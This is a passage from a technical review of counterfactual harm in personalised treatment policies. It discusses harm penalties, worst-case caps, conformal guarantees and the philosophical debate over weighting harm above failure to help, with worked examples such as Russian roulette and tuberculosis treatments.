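| Merged into one | 0.10 points | 0.14 points |

In Richens and colleagues' equation, the terms are separate, so a patient's gain from the drug has two independent sources of variation: the old uncertainty about the drug's effect and the change in the new term, −0.5*a*η. At 19.3 mg, their standard deviations are about 4 and 9.7 points, or 10.4 combined. At 16.7 mg, the combined figure is 9.0. The lower dose does less harm, and no other dose gives as much improvement with less harm, so the variance-averse choice is not strictly harmful.

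The claim holds if we merge all the noise into a single variable, as the paper's general formula for harm assumes. Each patient then keeps the same rank at every dose, and the standard deviation of the gain is the difference between the two outcomes' standard deviations. This is 10 − 4.0 = 6.0 points at 19.3 mg and 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 points at 16.7 mg, so the higher dose now does less harm.

Merging the noise made no difference before the shift, because the two terms that Richens and colleagues merged were both zero for an untreated patient. Merging matters after the shift because untreated patients then have noise of their own. The merged and unmerged versions predict the same spread of outcomes at every dose, so no trial of the kind Crippa and Orsini combined could show which is right.

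This weakens the example but supports the wider argument about coupling. A variance penalty isn't an average of fixed scores, so Theorem 4 doesn't strictly cover it. But the penalty depends only on how outcomes are distributed at each dose, so a variance-averse agent would choose the same dose in both versions. A harm-averse agent would behave differently in each, and would need information about which version was true.

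### Penalising harm over a course of treatment

A designer who doesn't know the coupling can assume one and see how much the policy changes under a different assumption. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for policies that make a sequence of decisions. They subtract a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome at each step, then train a policy to maximise the total. Their penalty is the same for a slight loss as for a severe one, unlike that of Richens and colleagues.

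In their introductory example, four patients choose between surgery and medication at two points in time. At the second, surgery gives a total outcome of 12 and medication gives 11, but surgery leaves two of the four worse off. Surgery gains 0.25 per patient over medication, with a harm rate of 0.5, so a penalty weight above 0.5 would make medication the better choice.

For real data, Li and colleagues assume a value for ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under two treatments. If both outcomes are normal, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the gain has a variance of

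*s*² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀,

and the harm rate is Φ(−*m*/*s*), where *m* is the average gain. The records can reveal everything in these formulas except ρ. A higher correlation makes the gain less variable, so a treatment that helps on average harms fewer people.

They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of computer-generated records. The policy chose among four combinations of drugs, one of which served as the default. The ranges below cover assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1:

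| Policy | Average outcome score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned, no penalty | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned, penalty weight 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12% to 13% |
| Learned, penalty weight 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 8% to 11% |
| Learned, penalty weight 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 7% to 8% |

The smallest penalty roughly halved the harm rate and lowered the average outcome by 6% to 12%. Larger penalties reduced harm further but also lowered the average outcome more. All the learned policies had better average outcomes and lower harm rates than the treatments in the records.

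These harm rates are estimates that depend on the assumed correlation, ρ, since even synthetic records show only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. By Li and colleagues' formula, a policy's harm rate should generally change with ρ, but they report 26.8% at all three values for the policy without a penalty. This suggests that they varied ρ when training the policies but not when measuring the harm. The results show that the penalty changes which treatments the policy chooses, but not how much the measured harm would change under a different coupling.

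## Can harm be limited when the causal model is unknown?

The data usually allow a range of harm rates. A designer can use the highest rate in that range instead of assuming a correlation between a patient's outcomes, then look for the policy with the best average outcome. A policy that keeps harm within a limit at the highest rate also does so at every other rate the data allow.

This approach doesn't need a causal model, but it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Trial data are consistent with a harm rate of 0% to 20% for each, so the designer must assume each kills 20% of patients, although treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived.

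### The price of assuming the worst

Suppose a hospital has only treatment 1 and wants to ensure that the treatment kills no more than 5% of all patients who would otherwise have lived. Of the patients it treats, 20% die, and without the causal model the hospital must allow for the possibility that all of them would have lived untreated. If it also has no facts that separate one patient from another, it can treat only a quarter of them, chosen at random, because 25% × 20% = 5%. Survival then falls from the 80% it would be if everyone were treated to 57.5%. Because treatment 1 in fact kills nobody who would have lived, the limit prevents no deaths, and 225 of every thousand patients die whom the drug would have saved.

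A penalty can be just as damaging. Suppose killing a patient counts *k* times as much as failing to save one. In the worst case, treating everyone changes the expected loss by 0.2(*k* − 1) − 0.3, so treating looks worse than not treating once *k* exceeds 2.5. A hospital that set *k* to 3 would withhold the drug even if it saves 30% of patients and harms none.

Real trials can give even stricter results. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) discusses a trial of the drug Xigris in 1,690 patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 31% of patients died without the drug and about 25% died with it, so the harm rate could have been anything from 0% to 25%. Under the worst-case rule, a hospital would reject the drug if *k* were above 1.24. Xigris increased serious bleeding, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2011, but the calculation uses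 only the death rates. It would also reject a drug with the same death rates and no side effects.

Better records reduce the benefit lost through caution. In the earlier example of an imperfect blood test, half of patients test positive for robustness. Of those who test positive, 90% are robust, compared with 10% of those who test negative.

| Test result | Survival untreated | Survival on treatment 1 | Gain | Highest possible harm rate | Gain ÷ harm |
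|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 4% | 1.5 |
| Negative | 10% | 64% | 54 points | 10% | 5.4 |

The hospital gets more benefit for each unit of possible harm by treating patients who test negative. Treating all of them uses up the 5% limit, since they are half of all patients and the drug could kill at most 10% of them. Overall survival is 77%, so caution now lowers survival by 3 percentage points instead of 22.5.

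Wu, Jiang and Luo prove that a cap on harm is equivalent to a penalty if the harm rates are known. When the cap forces a hospital to give up some benefit, the best policy treats a group only if the drug saves more than 1 + β times as many people as it kills, where β is larger for tighter caps. A designer can therefore choose a cap, which may be easier to explain to patients, and then calculate the equivalent penalty.

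They also suggest asking experts how a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are related. If patients who would survive untreated are at least as likely as others to survive on the drug, the highest possible harm rate in the running example is 50% × 20% = 10%. A 5% cap would then let the hospital treat half of its patients instead of a quarter. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early method for limiting harm that depends on a similar assumption.

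The assumption is risky because the data can't confirm it. It holds for treatment 1 at first, but not after the shift that makes the drug kill robust patients. A hospital that relied on the assumption and set a 10% cap would treat everyone. After the shift, the drug would kill 20% of them, with no change in the survival rate.

### A utility that depends on both outcomes

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, developed a method for learning a policy when causing a death counts for more than failing to prevent one. They assign a value to treating each response type, compared with not treating it:

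| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives with treatment** | −*c* | *g* − *c* |
| **Dies with treatment** | −*l* − *c* | −*c* |

Here *g* is the value of saving someone, *l* is the loss from killing someone, and *c* is the cost of treatment. The ratio *l*/*g* is the weight *k* used above. For a group of patients with the same recorded facts, the expected gain from treatment is

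*g* × (average effect) − (*l* − *g*) × (harm rate) − *c*.

As with the scores discussed earlier, the harm rate drops out of the expected gain only if *l* equals *g*. Otherwise the data give only a range for the gain.

Ben-Michael and colleagues look for a minimax rule, the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Loss is always measured relative to another policy, and they consider three such comparisons. If the alternative is to treat nobody, the worst case is that the drug kills as many people as is consistent with the data. If the alternative is to treat everybody, the worst case is that the drug kills as few people as is consistent with the data, because withholding it then forgoes the most benefit.

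The remaining alternative is the best policy available to someone who knew the harm rates. The loss relative to that policy is called regret. In the running example, with no treatment cost, there are two ways to go wrong:

- The hospital gives the drug and it kills 20% of patients. The regret is 0.2(*k* − 1) − 0.3, if this is positive.
- The hospital withholds the drug and it would have killed nobody. The regret is 0.3.

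Giving the drug has the smaller maximum regret as long as *k* is below 4. Choosing by maximum regret is the same as assuming that the harm rate is 10%, the middle of its range, which is correct for treatment 2 and too high for treatment 1.

| Basis for the decision | Weights at which the hospital gives the drug |
|---|---|
| Worst case compared with treating nobody | *k* up to 2.5 |
| Minimax regret | *k* up to 4 |
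| Worst case compared with treating everybody | any *k* above 1 |
| True causal model, treatment 1 | any *k* above 1 |
| True causal model, treatment 2 | *k* up to 4 |

So the designer has to choose a comparison policy as well as a weight. At *k* = 3, a hospital that compares its policy with treating nobody withholds both drugs, while one that minimises regret gives both, and more trial data wouldn't settle which hospital is right.

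To learn such a rule from records, a program first estimates each patient's chance of survival with and without treatment. The drug can't kill more people than would survive without it, or more than die with it, and the program uses its estimates to tell which of these limits on the harm rate is lower and so applies. It then weights each patient's record and fits a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, that minimises the worst-case loss. The program is most likely to choose the wrong limit when the two are nearly equal, but the mistake then does little damage. In simulations, the true regret fell with more data but then levelled off, because the harm rate can't be determined from any amount of data.

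The original method handles only yes-or-no outcomes. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) applies worst-case regret to outcomes with several ordered grades.

### When to use a heart catheter

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors insert a tube into the artery leading to the lungs to help with diagnosis. The records covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. They estimated that the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points, although it may lead to life-saving treatment for some patients.

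One set of rules depended only on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. When killing and failing to save had equal weight, only patients with no such order and a chance of survival below 50% received the catheter. As the weight on killing rose to twice that on failing to save, this threshold fell under the rule based on comparison with never using the catheter, until nobody received one. The minimax-regret rule changed less, and some patients with poor prospects still received the catheter under it.

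Another set used decision trees based on ten clinical facts. The results show how much uncertainty remains:

| Policy | Could harm up to | Could fail to help up to |
|---|---|---|
| Use the catheter on almost nobody | almost 0% | 25% |
| Equal weights | 6% | just over 18% |
| Use the catheter on almost everybody | 30% | almost 0% |

The equal-weight policy had lower estimated mortality than either extreme. Moving towards never using the catheter reduces the greatest possible harm but increases expected deaths. These estimates assume that the records include everything that affects both catheter use and death. Doctors may have used the catheter on patients who looked sicker in ways the records missed, which would make the procedure seem more dangerous than it is.

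### A cap for the next patient

The bounds can be no more accurate than the estimated survival rates used to compute them. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, propose a method that caps the probability that a new patient receives a treatment that makes the outcome worse than it would have been without treatment. The cap holds for a randomised trial of any size, even if the prediction model is poor.

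The method relies on a warning sign. A patient whom the drug would kill must either die in the treated group or survive in the untreated group. Many other patients do the same, so counting everyone with this sign overstates the harm, which keeps the cap safe. For a trial that assigns half of its patients to each group, the method works as follows:

1. Use part of the trial data to train a model that ranks patients by their expected gain divided by their highest possible harm rate.
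2. In the rest of the data, flag every treated patient who died and every untreated patient who survived.
3. Count the flagged patients who rank at least as high as the new patient.
4. Add one to the count, and divide by one more than the number of patients in this part of the data.
5. Treat the new patient only if the result is no higher than the cap and the model predicts an average benefit.

With 999 patients in the second part and a cap of 5%, the new patient gets the drug only if at most 49 flagged patients rank as high or higher.

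We can see why this works by listing all 1,000 patients, including the new one. Those whom the drug would kill come first, in order of rank, followed by everyone else. The new patient is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the chance of being among the first 50 is 5%. If the method recommends the drug to a new patient whom the drug would kill, that patient must be among the first 50, because everyone above them on the list has a flag and at most 49 flagged patients rank that high. This mistake can therefore happen at most 5% of the time.

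Jin and Egami reduce the overcounting by using, for each kind of patient, only the trial group in which flags are rarer. In the running example, the flagged patients are the 20% of treated patients who die and the 50% of untreated patients who survive, so the method would count only treated patients. The flagged share is then 20%, which equals the highest possible harm rate.

The policy needs the ranking to be useful, since treating a random 5% of patients would also satisfy a 5% cap. Jin and Egami prove that the policy's average outcome approaches the best possible under the worst-case cap as the prediction models become accurate. The cap holds only on average over possible trials and patients, so one trial could produce a policy that exceeds it, and the harm could fall mostly on one group. Jin and Egami suggest applying the method separately within groups that need their own protection.

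For observational records, the guarantee is only approximate and holds in large samples if researchers correctly model either who gets treated or how patients fare. In simulations designed to make both models wrong, the policies moderately exceeded the cap.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami tested their method on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. The control group had a neutral conversation with ChatGPT. The outcome was whether a person's belief score ended below 50. Someone counts as harmed if their score would have ended below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. The cap on harm was 2.5%.

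| Policy | People treated, out of 667 | Estimated highest harm rate | Belief score below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, for the most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

Jin and Egami say that treating everybody breaks the cap, but 3.9% is the estimated highest harm rate the data allow, and the persuasive conversations may have harmed nobody. On these estimates, the policy with the best average outcome withholds the conversation from 62 people and prevents at most about 10 cases of harm, while about 13 fewer people end up with a score below 50. Neither difference is estimated precisely, because the standard errors for the last three policies are about one percentage point for harm rates and two for outcomes.

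*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a related method for limiting harm from systems that give people a short list of possible answers and ask them to choose from it. Such a list can improve average accuracy, but it harms a person who would have been right without it and is wrong with it. For example, a doctor who would have made the correct diagnosis can't choose it if the list omits it. The method keeps the frequency of harm below a level the user sets, under some assumptions about how people choose. People's predictions from two studies showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

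### Several treatments and an existing policy

Hospitals usually have a treatment policy already and must decide which patients to switch to another treatment. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) measure harm against each patient's current treatment and look for the changes that most improve the average outcome while keeping worst-case harm under a cap. They rank groups of patients by a priority score, which is the gain from switching to the group's best treatment divided by the highest possible harm of the switch.

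Their example has two kinds of patients and three treatments. The figures below cover every group that isn't already on its best treatment:

| Patients and current treatment | Success rate now | Success rate on best treatment | Gain | Highest possible harm rate | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1, treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Kind 1, treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.3 |
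| Kind 2, treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8.0 |
| Kind 2, treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6.0 |

Someone who looked only at average gain would switch the first group first. The priority score ranks both groups of kind 2 ahead of it, because their best treatment fails too rarely to harm many people.

Scauda and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least one optimal policy either moves patients straight to their group's best treatment or doesn't move them at all, which they call leapfrogging. Moving patients of kind 2 from treatment 0 to treatment 1 would gain 10 points and could harm up to 35% of them. Moving them to treatment 2 instead would gain 40 points and could harm at most 5%, so moving them only to treatment 1 has no advantage.

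An intermediate treatment can be useful when outcomes come in degrees. In another of their examples, the current treatment gives 30% of patients a score of 2 and the rest 0. A safe alternative gives everyone a score of 1, and a stronger one gives 60% of patients a score of 2 and the rest 0. Switching everyone to the safe treatment raises the average from 0.6 to 1, with an expected harm of 0.3. Switching two-thirds of patients to the stronger treatment gives the same average, but the expected harm could be as high as 0.4. The general theorem rules out such cases by requiring that, for every possible score, the best treatment gives patients at least as good a chance of scoring at least that high as any other treatment does.

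Scauda and colleagues illustrated the ranking with data on 987 patients from I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial with ten treatment groups. The worst-case score ranked the possible switches quite differently from the average gain, with a rank correlation of 0.61. But the ranking was unstable. In simulations with groups the same size as the trial's, the method found only about half of the switches that truly belonged in the top three or top six. They warn against using the results as clinical advice, partly because patients' chances of getting each treatment changed during the trial.

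A default based on current practice can preserve existing mistakes, and a cap on worst-case harm makes them harder to correct. Suppose a hospital uses treatment 2, and treatment 1 improves until 85% of patients survive on it. Switching everyone to treatment 1 would raise survival by 5 percentage points but could harm up to 15% of patients, so a 5% cap would let the hospital switch only a third of its patients.

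Yan and colleagues suggest that a cap could also apply to a single causal route. If most of the possible harm comes from a drug's toxicity, doctors might reduce the toxicity instead of giving up the drug.

### Sequences of decisions

The penalty that Li, Wu and Shi use for sequences of decisions relies on an assumed correlation instead of the worst case. They prove that the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy under the penalty as the estimates improve. This result does not cap the harm, because if the best policy under the penalty harms 12% of patients, a program that learns it perfectly will also harm 12%. They also show that, for each penalty weight, the best policy under the penalty is also the best under some cap on harm. But if the assumed correlation is wrong, the actual harm may exceed that cap.

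The correlations they tried on the HIV records were 0, 0.5 and 1, none of which is close to the worst case. Suppose outcomes with and without a drug are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the drug raises the average by half of that. Their formula gives these harm rates:

| Assumption about the two outcomes | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 1 | 0% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 31% |
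| Correlation of 0 | 36% |
| Correlation of −1 | 40% |

The upper limit is higher than even the last figure, because the formula also assumes that the two outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Without that assumption, the same two sets of outcomes allow a harm rate of up to 80%. A true worst-case penalty would therefore be much larger than any in the study, and would probably lower the average outcome further.

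### Limits on harm after a shift

These methods assume that new patients resemble those in the data, but worst-case limits still hold if the coupling changes and survival rates stay the same. Suppose the hospital with the 5% cap gives treatment 1 to a quarter of its patients, and the drug then starts killing robust patients without changing survival rates. It now kills 20% of those who take it, or 5% of all patients. This is still within the cap, because the cap already allowed for every coupling consistent with the survival rates. The same reasoning applies to Jin and Egami's cap, because the trial data would look the same whichever coupling was true.

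This protection limits the amount of harm but doesn't prevent needless harm. Treatments 1 and 2 have identical worst-case figures, so a policy could still choose the drug that kills more people even though both have the same survival rate.

A change in survival rates can push harm above the limit. If the share of patients allergic to treatment 2 doubles to 40%, the treatment's highest possible harm rate also doubles. A policy that gives treatment 2 to a quarter of patients could then harm 10% of all patients, twice the limit, until the hospital collects new data and cuts the treatment's use to an eighth of patients. Jin and Egami outline a way to correct for changes in the mix of patients by giving more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones. This correction doesn't cover changes in how patients with the same recorded facts respond to treatment.

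In the table, "suitable data" means a randomised trial or records that include every common cause of treatment and outcome.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Cost in average outcome | After a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Suitable data, a yes-or-no outcome, weights and a comparison policy | The smallest worst-case loss, with no fixed cap on harm | Higher estimated mortality when the catheter rule becomes very cautious | Holds if only the coupling changes |
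| Jin and Egami | Suitable data, a yes-or-no outcome and a cap | Average harm within the cap, exactly for trials and approximately for other records | 2 percentage points out of 27 in the ChatGPT experiment | Holds if only the coupling changes, and can adjust for a known change in the mix of patients |
| Scauda and colleagues | Accurate outcome rates for every treatment, the current policy and a cap | The best average outcome under a worst-case cap, if the rates are right | Depends on the cap, with no figure for the cancer trial | Holds if only the coupling changes |
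| Li, Wu and Shi | Suitable records of repeated decisions, an assumed correlation and a penalty | Harm close to that of the best penalised policy, if the assumption is right | 6% to 19% on the synthetic HIV records | Can fail even if only the coupling changes |

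## Is it rational to weigh harm more heavily than failure to help?

The methods for limiting harm all assume that a death a treatment causes deserves more weight than a death it fails to prevent. The statisticians Dawid and Senn reject this approach as "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They defend ordinary decision theory, in which the doctor should pick the option with the higher expected utility. A doctor can estimate a patient's chances with and without a drug from the records of similar patients, but nobody can find out the patient's response type, so they argue that it should play no part in the choice.

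Dawid and Senn also give an example in which counting harm three times as heavily as benefit lowers the recovery rate from 49% to 21%. These are the survival rates for men with and without the drug in Mueller and Pearl's invented trial, where the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Three times 21 is 63, which is more than 49, so the doctor withholds the drug and 28 more men in every hundred die.

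### Interventionist harm

In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud turn this position into a rival definition. An action does interventionist harm if it lowers the average outcome among patients who share the same relevant facts, *x*:

*E*[*U*(*a*, *x*, *Yₐ*) | *x*] < *E*[*U*(0, *x*, *Y*₀) | *x*].

The relevant facts are those the doctor can measure before treatment, provided the evidence shows whether the treatment helps or hurts patients who share them on average. Treatment 2 raises average survival, so it does no interventionist harm if the doctor knows nothing else about the patient. If the hospital buys the blood test for robustness, giving treatment 2 to a robust patient becomes harmful, because it lowers survival in that group. Whether the same dose harms the same patient therefore depends on whether the hospital has the test. This is odd as an account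 of what happened to the patient, but it makes sense as guidance for a doctor, who can act only on what she knows.

Sarvet and Stensrud say they don't promote either definition, but their objections are to the counterfactual one. The first draws on the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that doctors have a duty not to inflict harm and a duty not to impose risks of harm, and that a doctor breaches the second by departing from a standard of due care. Suppose trials show that two treatments are equally good. A doctor who gives either one meets the standard, even if some patients would have done better on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud infer that "harm" in the doctor's maxim can't simply mean counterfactual harm. But the example shows only that the doctor did nothing wrong. Someone who separates harm from blame could still say that the treatment harmed the patients who would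 have done better on the other.

They also warn that if policymakers give extra weight to harm, "in general, more people will die". This is true of almost any policy that aims at something besides survival, and defenders of the extra weight can accept it, since they think some deaths are worse than others. The warning also doesn't apply to ties. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2 doesn't increase deaths, so a designer who used harm only to break exact ties would never lower survival.

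Sarvet and Stensrud's most serious objection is that patients almost never learn their own response type, so they can't tell afterwards how well a decision turned out by a counterfactual standard, and no hospital can compare two policies on that standard by direct observation. Sarvet and Stensrud think a regulator who adopted it would force everyone to conform to "an unverifiable metaphysics".

In an early reply to Dawid, Pearl argued that counterfactuals "carry as clear an empirical message as any scientific laws". For example, the law that relates a spring's stretch to the weight hanging from it also implies how far the spring would have stretched under a different weight. But we trust that implication because we can hang many weights on the same spring. We cannot retest a patient who died under treatment 2, and no trial of that treatment yields a law about who would have lived without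 it.

American malpractice law seems to favour the counterfactual side, because courts use a but-for test. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that, on one reading, a doctor is liable only if it was certain at the time that such a patient would die with the treatment and live without it. Survival rates of 0% with the treatment and 100% without it would establish this, so a court wouldn't need the coupling. This argument depends on the law requiring certainty. If a court asked only whether treatment 2 more likely than not caused a death, the trial results couldn't settle the question, because they are consistent with the treatment having caused anywhere from none to all of the deaths among treated patients.

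### Mueller and Pearl's reply

Mueller and Pearl think that a doctor treating one person wants to know the effect on that person, and that the average effect among similar people is only a substitute. In a later commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's article, they argued that good policies need counterfactuals, citing the hypothetical drug whose danger to men emerged only when they combined a trial with a survey. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers find indispensable even when every quantity they care about is real.

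Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that this comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analyst got to use the survey. An interventionist can also use it, by treating a man's own choice as a relevant fact, and will then detect the same danger. They prove that this holds whenever the trial and the survey represent the same population. In that case, the combined data prove that a drug does counterfactual harm exactly when they prove that it does interventionist harm to people who would choose it or to people who would avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud also note that mathematicians have often found ways to do without imaginary numbers.

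More surprisingly, they also show that if the data fix the harm rate at a single value above zero, then among people who would choose the drug, it either harms nobody or helps nobody, and the same is true among people who would avoid it. In that case, a doctor who asks patients what they would choose never has to weigh harm against benefit, so giving harm extra weight doesn't change her decisions.

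The same would be true if the doctor knew the drug's effect on each person, as Mueller and Pearl would like. She would treat exactly the people it saves. The extra weight on harm matters only when she can't separate those people from the ones the drug kills. The rejoinder concerns how to detect harm, so it doesn't settle what to do in that case. Two doctors who agree about how many patients treatment 2 kills and saves could still disagree about whether to give it, if one puts enough extra weight on killing.

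### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, test the extra weight on a choice between two revolvers. The usual gun has six chambers and one bullet, and the new gun has seven chambers and one bullet. Switching to the new gun lowers a player's risk of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, 42 players divide as follows:

| | Lives with seven chambers | Dies with seven chambers | Total |
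|---|---|---|---|
| **Lives with six chambers** | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| **Dies with six chambers** | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| **Total** | 36 | 6 | 42 |

Switching saves six players and kills five. If killing someone loses one point and saving someone gains half a point, the expected value of switching is

½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21.

A player who held these values should keep the six-chamber gun, even though it kills one more player in every 42. The same is true for any weight on killing above 6/5. Gelman and Mikhaeil find this conclusion absurd, and players would almost certainly agree.

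The answer depends on the coupling. If everyone who would die with the new gun would also die with the old one, switching would save one player in 42 and kill none.

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't want to give up the extra weight entirely. They suggest stochastic potential outcomes, in which a player has a chance of survival with each gun instead of a fixed fate. Every player's chance is 5/6 with the old gun and 6/7 with the new one. The weights then apply to the change in each player's chance, which is a gain for everyone:

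½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

The value is now positive, so the player should switch. This calculation averages over the spins and then compares the guns, instead of comparing each player's two outcomes before averaging, as the earlier one did.

They contrast the guns with two antidotes to a deadly snakebite. The usual antidote fails in the one-sixth of people with a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the one-seventh with a different, unrelated condition. The survival rates match those of the guns, but each person's response is now a fixed trait, and giving harm extra weight favours keeping the old antidote. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the answers can differ between the two cases, because changing the antidote sacrifices particular people and changing the gun does not.

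The same distinction affects treatment 2. If robustness and the allergy are both fixed traits, the drug kills 10% of all patients, all of whom would have lived without it. If robustness is a trait but the fatal reaction is pure chance, the drug lowers each robust patient's chance of survival by 20 points. Half of all patients are robust, so the expected harm is still 10%. If recovery without treatment is also pure chance, the drug raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, and the expected harm is zero. The survival rates are the same in all three cases.

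It isn't always obvious which version to use. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six, and could arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by seven instead. Each customer's number fixes their fate, but the trait is so arbitrary that Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the outcome as chance. They conclude that the choice depends on why someone wanted to give harm extra weight. A designer would therefore have to decide which hidden differences between people matter morally, in addition to choosing a weight.

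### Is there a fact about who would have lived?

Suppose a player dies with the seven-chamber gun after a truly random spin, and we ask whether that player would have lived with the other gun. In Pearl's framework the question has a definite answer, because hidden details, such as the exact force on the cylinder, determine every outcome. Dawid denies that these hidden variables always correspond to real properties. When they don't, he thinks the question is meaningless.

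Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that a causal model shouldn't contain variables that stand for nothing real, and argues that without them, even some simple systems have no deterministic model. But he agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals are still meaningful. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome, any remaining variation is chance. The potential outcomes must then be independent once we fix those causes, so what happened under one action gives no further information about what would have happened under another.

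On this account, there is no fact about whether the dead player would have lived with the six-chamber gun, only a probability of 5/6, the same as for anyone else who uses that gun. The chance that the new gun kills a player who would have lived with the old one is therefore 1/7 × 5/6, or 5/42, the same figure that led to the paradox. Accepting that the spin is pure chance does not remove the paradox by itself. Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid it because they also compare chances of survival instead of outcomes.

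Comparing chances seems right for the guns, since switching makes every player safer and nobody loses a life they would definitely have kept. This comparison is harder to apply in medicine. Beckers restricts his account to models that include every cause, which he admits are hard to find except for systems people have built, such as computer programs and factories. When a drug kills one patient in five, doctors seldom know whether an undiscovered gene explains all the deaths or some were bad luck.

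### Harm comparisons that run in a circle

The guns involve two options and two outcomes. With more of each, comparisons of harm can fail to produce a ranking at all. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, give an invented example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

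| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1: death (1/6 of patients) | 4: infection stays latent (5/6) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2: infection that resists strong antibiotics (1/2) | 5: cure with side effects (1/2) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3: infection that resists weak antibiotics (5/6) | 6: cure without side effects (1/6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital changes its standard treatment whenever the change would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. The coupling is unknown, so each comparison gives a range:

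| Change | Patients who benefit | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| Weak antibiotics to no treatment | 67% to 83% | 17% to 33% |

The hospital makes all of these changes and ends up where it started. This happens under any coupling, so learning more about the patients' response types wouldn't help. Interventionist harm doesn't cause this problem. If the numbers from 1 to 6 measure utility, all three options average 3.5, and none does interventionist harm compared with another.

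The circle arises because the hospital counts how many patients are better or worse off and ignores by how much. Strong antibiotics spare one-sixth of patients from death, while weak antibiotics might spare one-sixth only side effects, but the hospital counts both benefits equally. Expected utility accounts for the size of each gain, but the ranking then depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

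In this example, weighing harm more heavily breaks the circle, but it also makes the hospital's choice depend on where it began, which is not reassuring. If each patient harmed counts for more than twice as much as each patient who benefits, a hospital that gives no treatment keeps giving none, and one that uses strong antibiotics keeps using them.

The measure that Richens and colleagues propose is less vulnerable to this problem. It includes the size of each loss, and if the default stays fixed, every option gets a single score, so the ranking can't run in a circle. The problem returns only if the default changes each time the hospital adopts a new standard of care, though that is what happens in real hospitals. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that they constructed their example to show the circle as clearly as possible, and that a circle can't arise when harm and benefit have equal weight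 and the only outcomes are life and death.

### An axiomatic defence

Economists usually judge whether preferences are rational by the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person must be able to compare any two gambles, and must not prefer gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who prefers one gamble to another must still do so when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. Small enough changes in the odds must not reverse a strict preference. Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as though maximising an expected utility. Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that a utility that depends on unrealised outcomes violates these axioms.

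Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that this depends on what the gambles' outcomes include. An ordinary outcome might be "the patient took the drug and lived", while theirs also include what would have happened otherwise, such as "and would have died without it". They show that preferences between these fuller gambles satisfy the axioms exactly when they come from maximising an expected counterfactual utility. A utility that gives extra weight to killing is one example, so that weighting is coherent by this definition.

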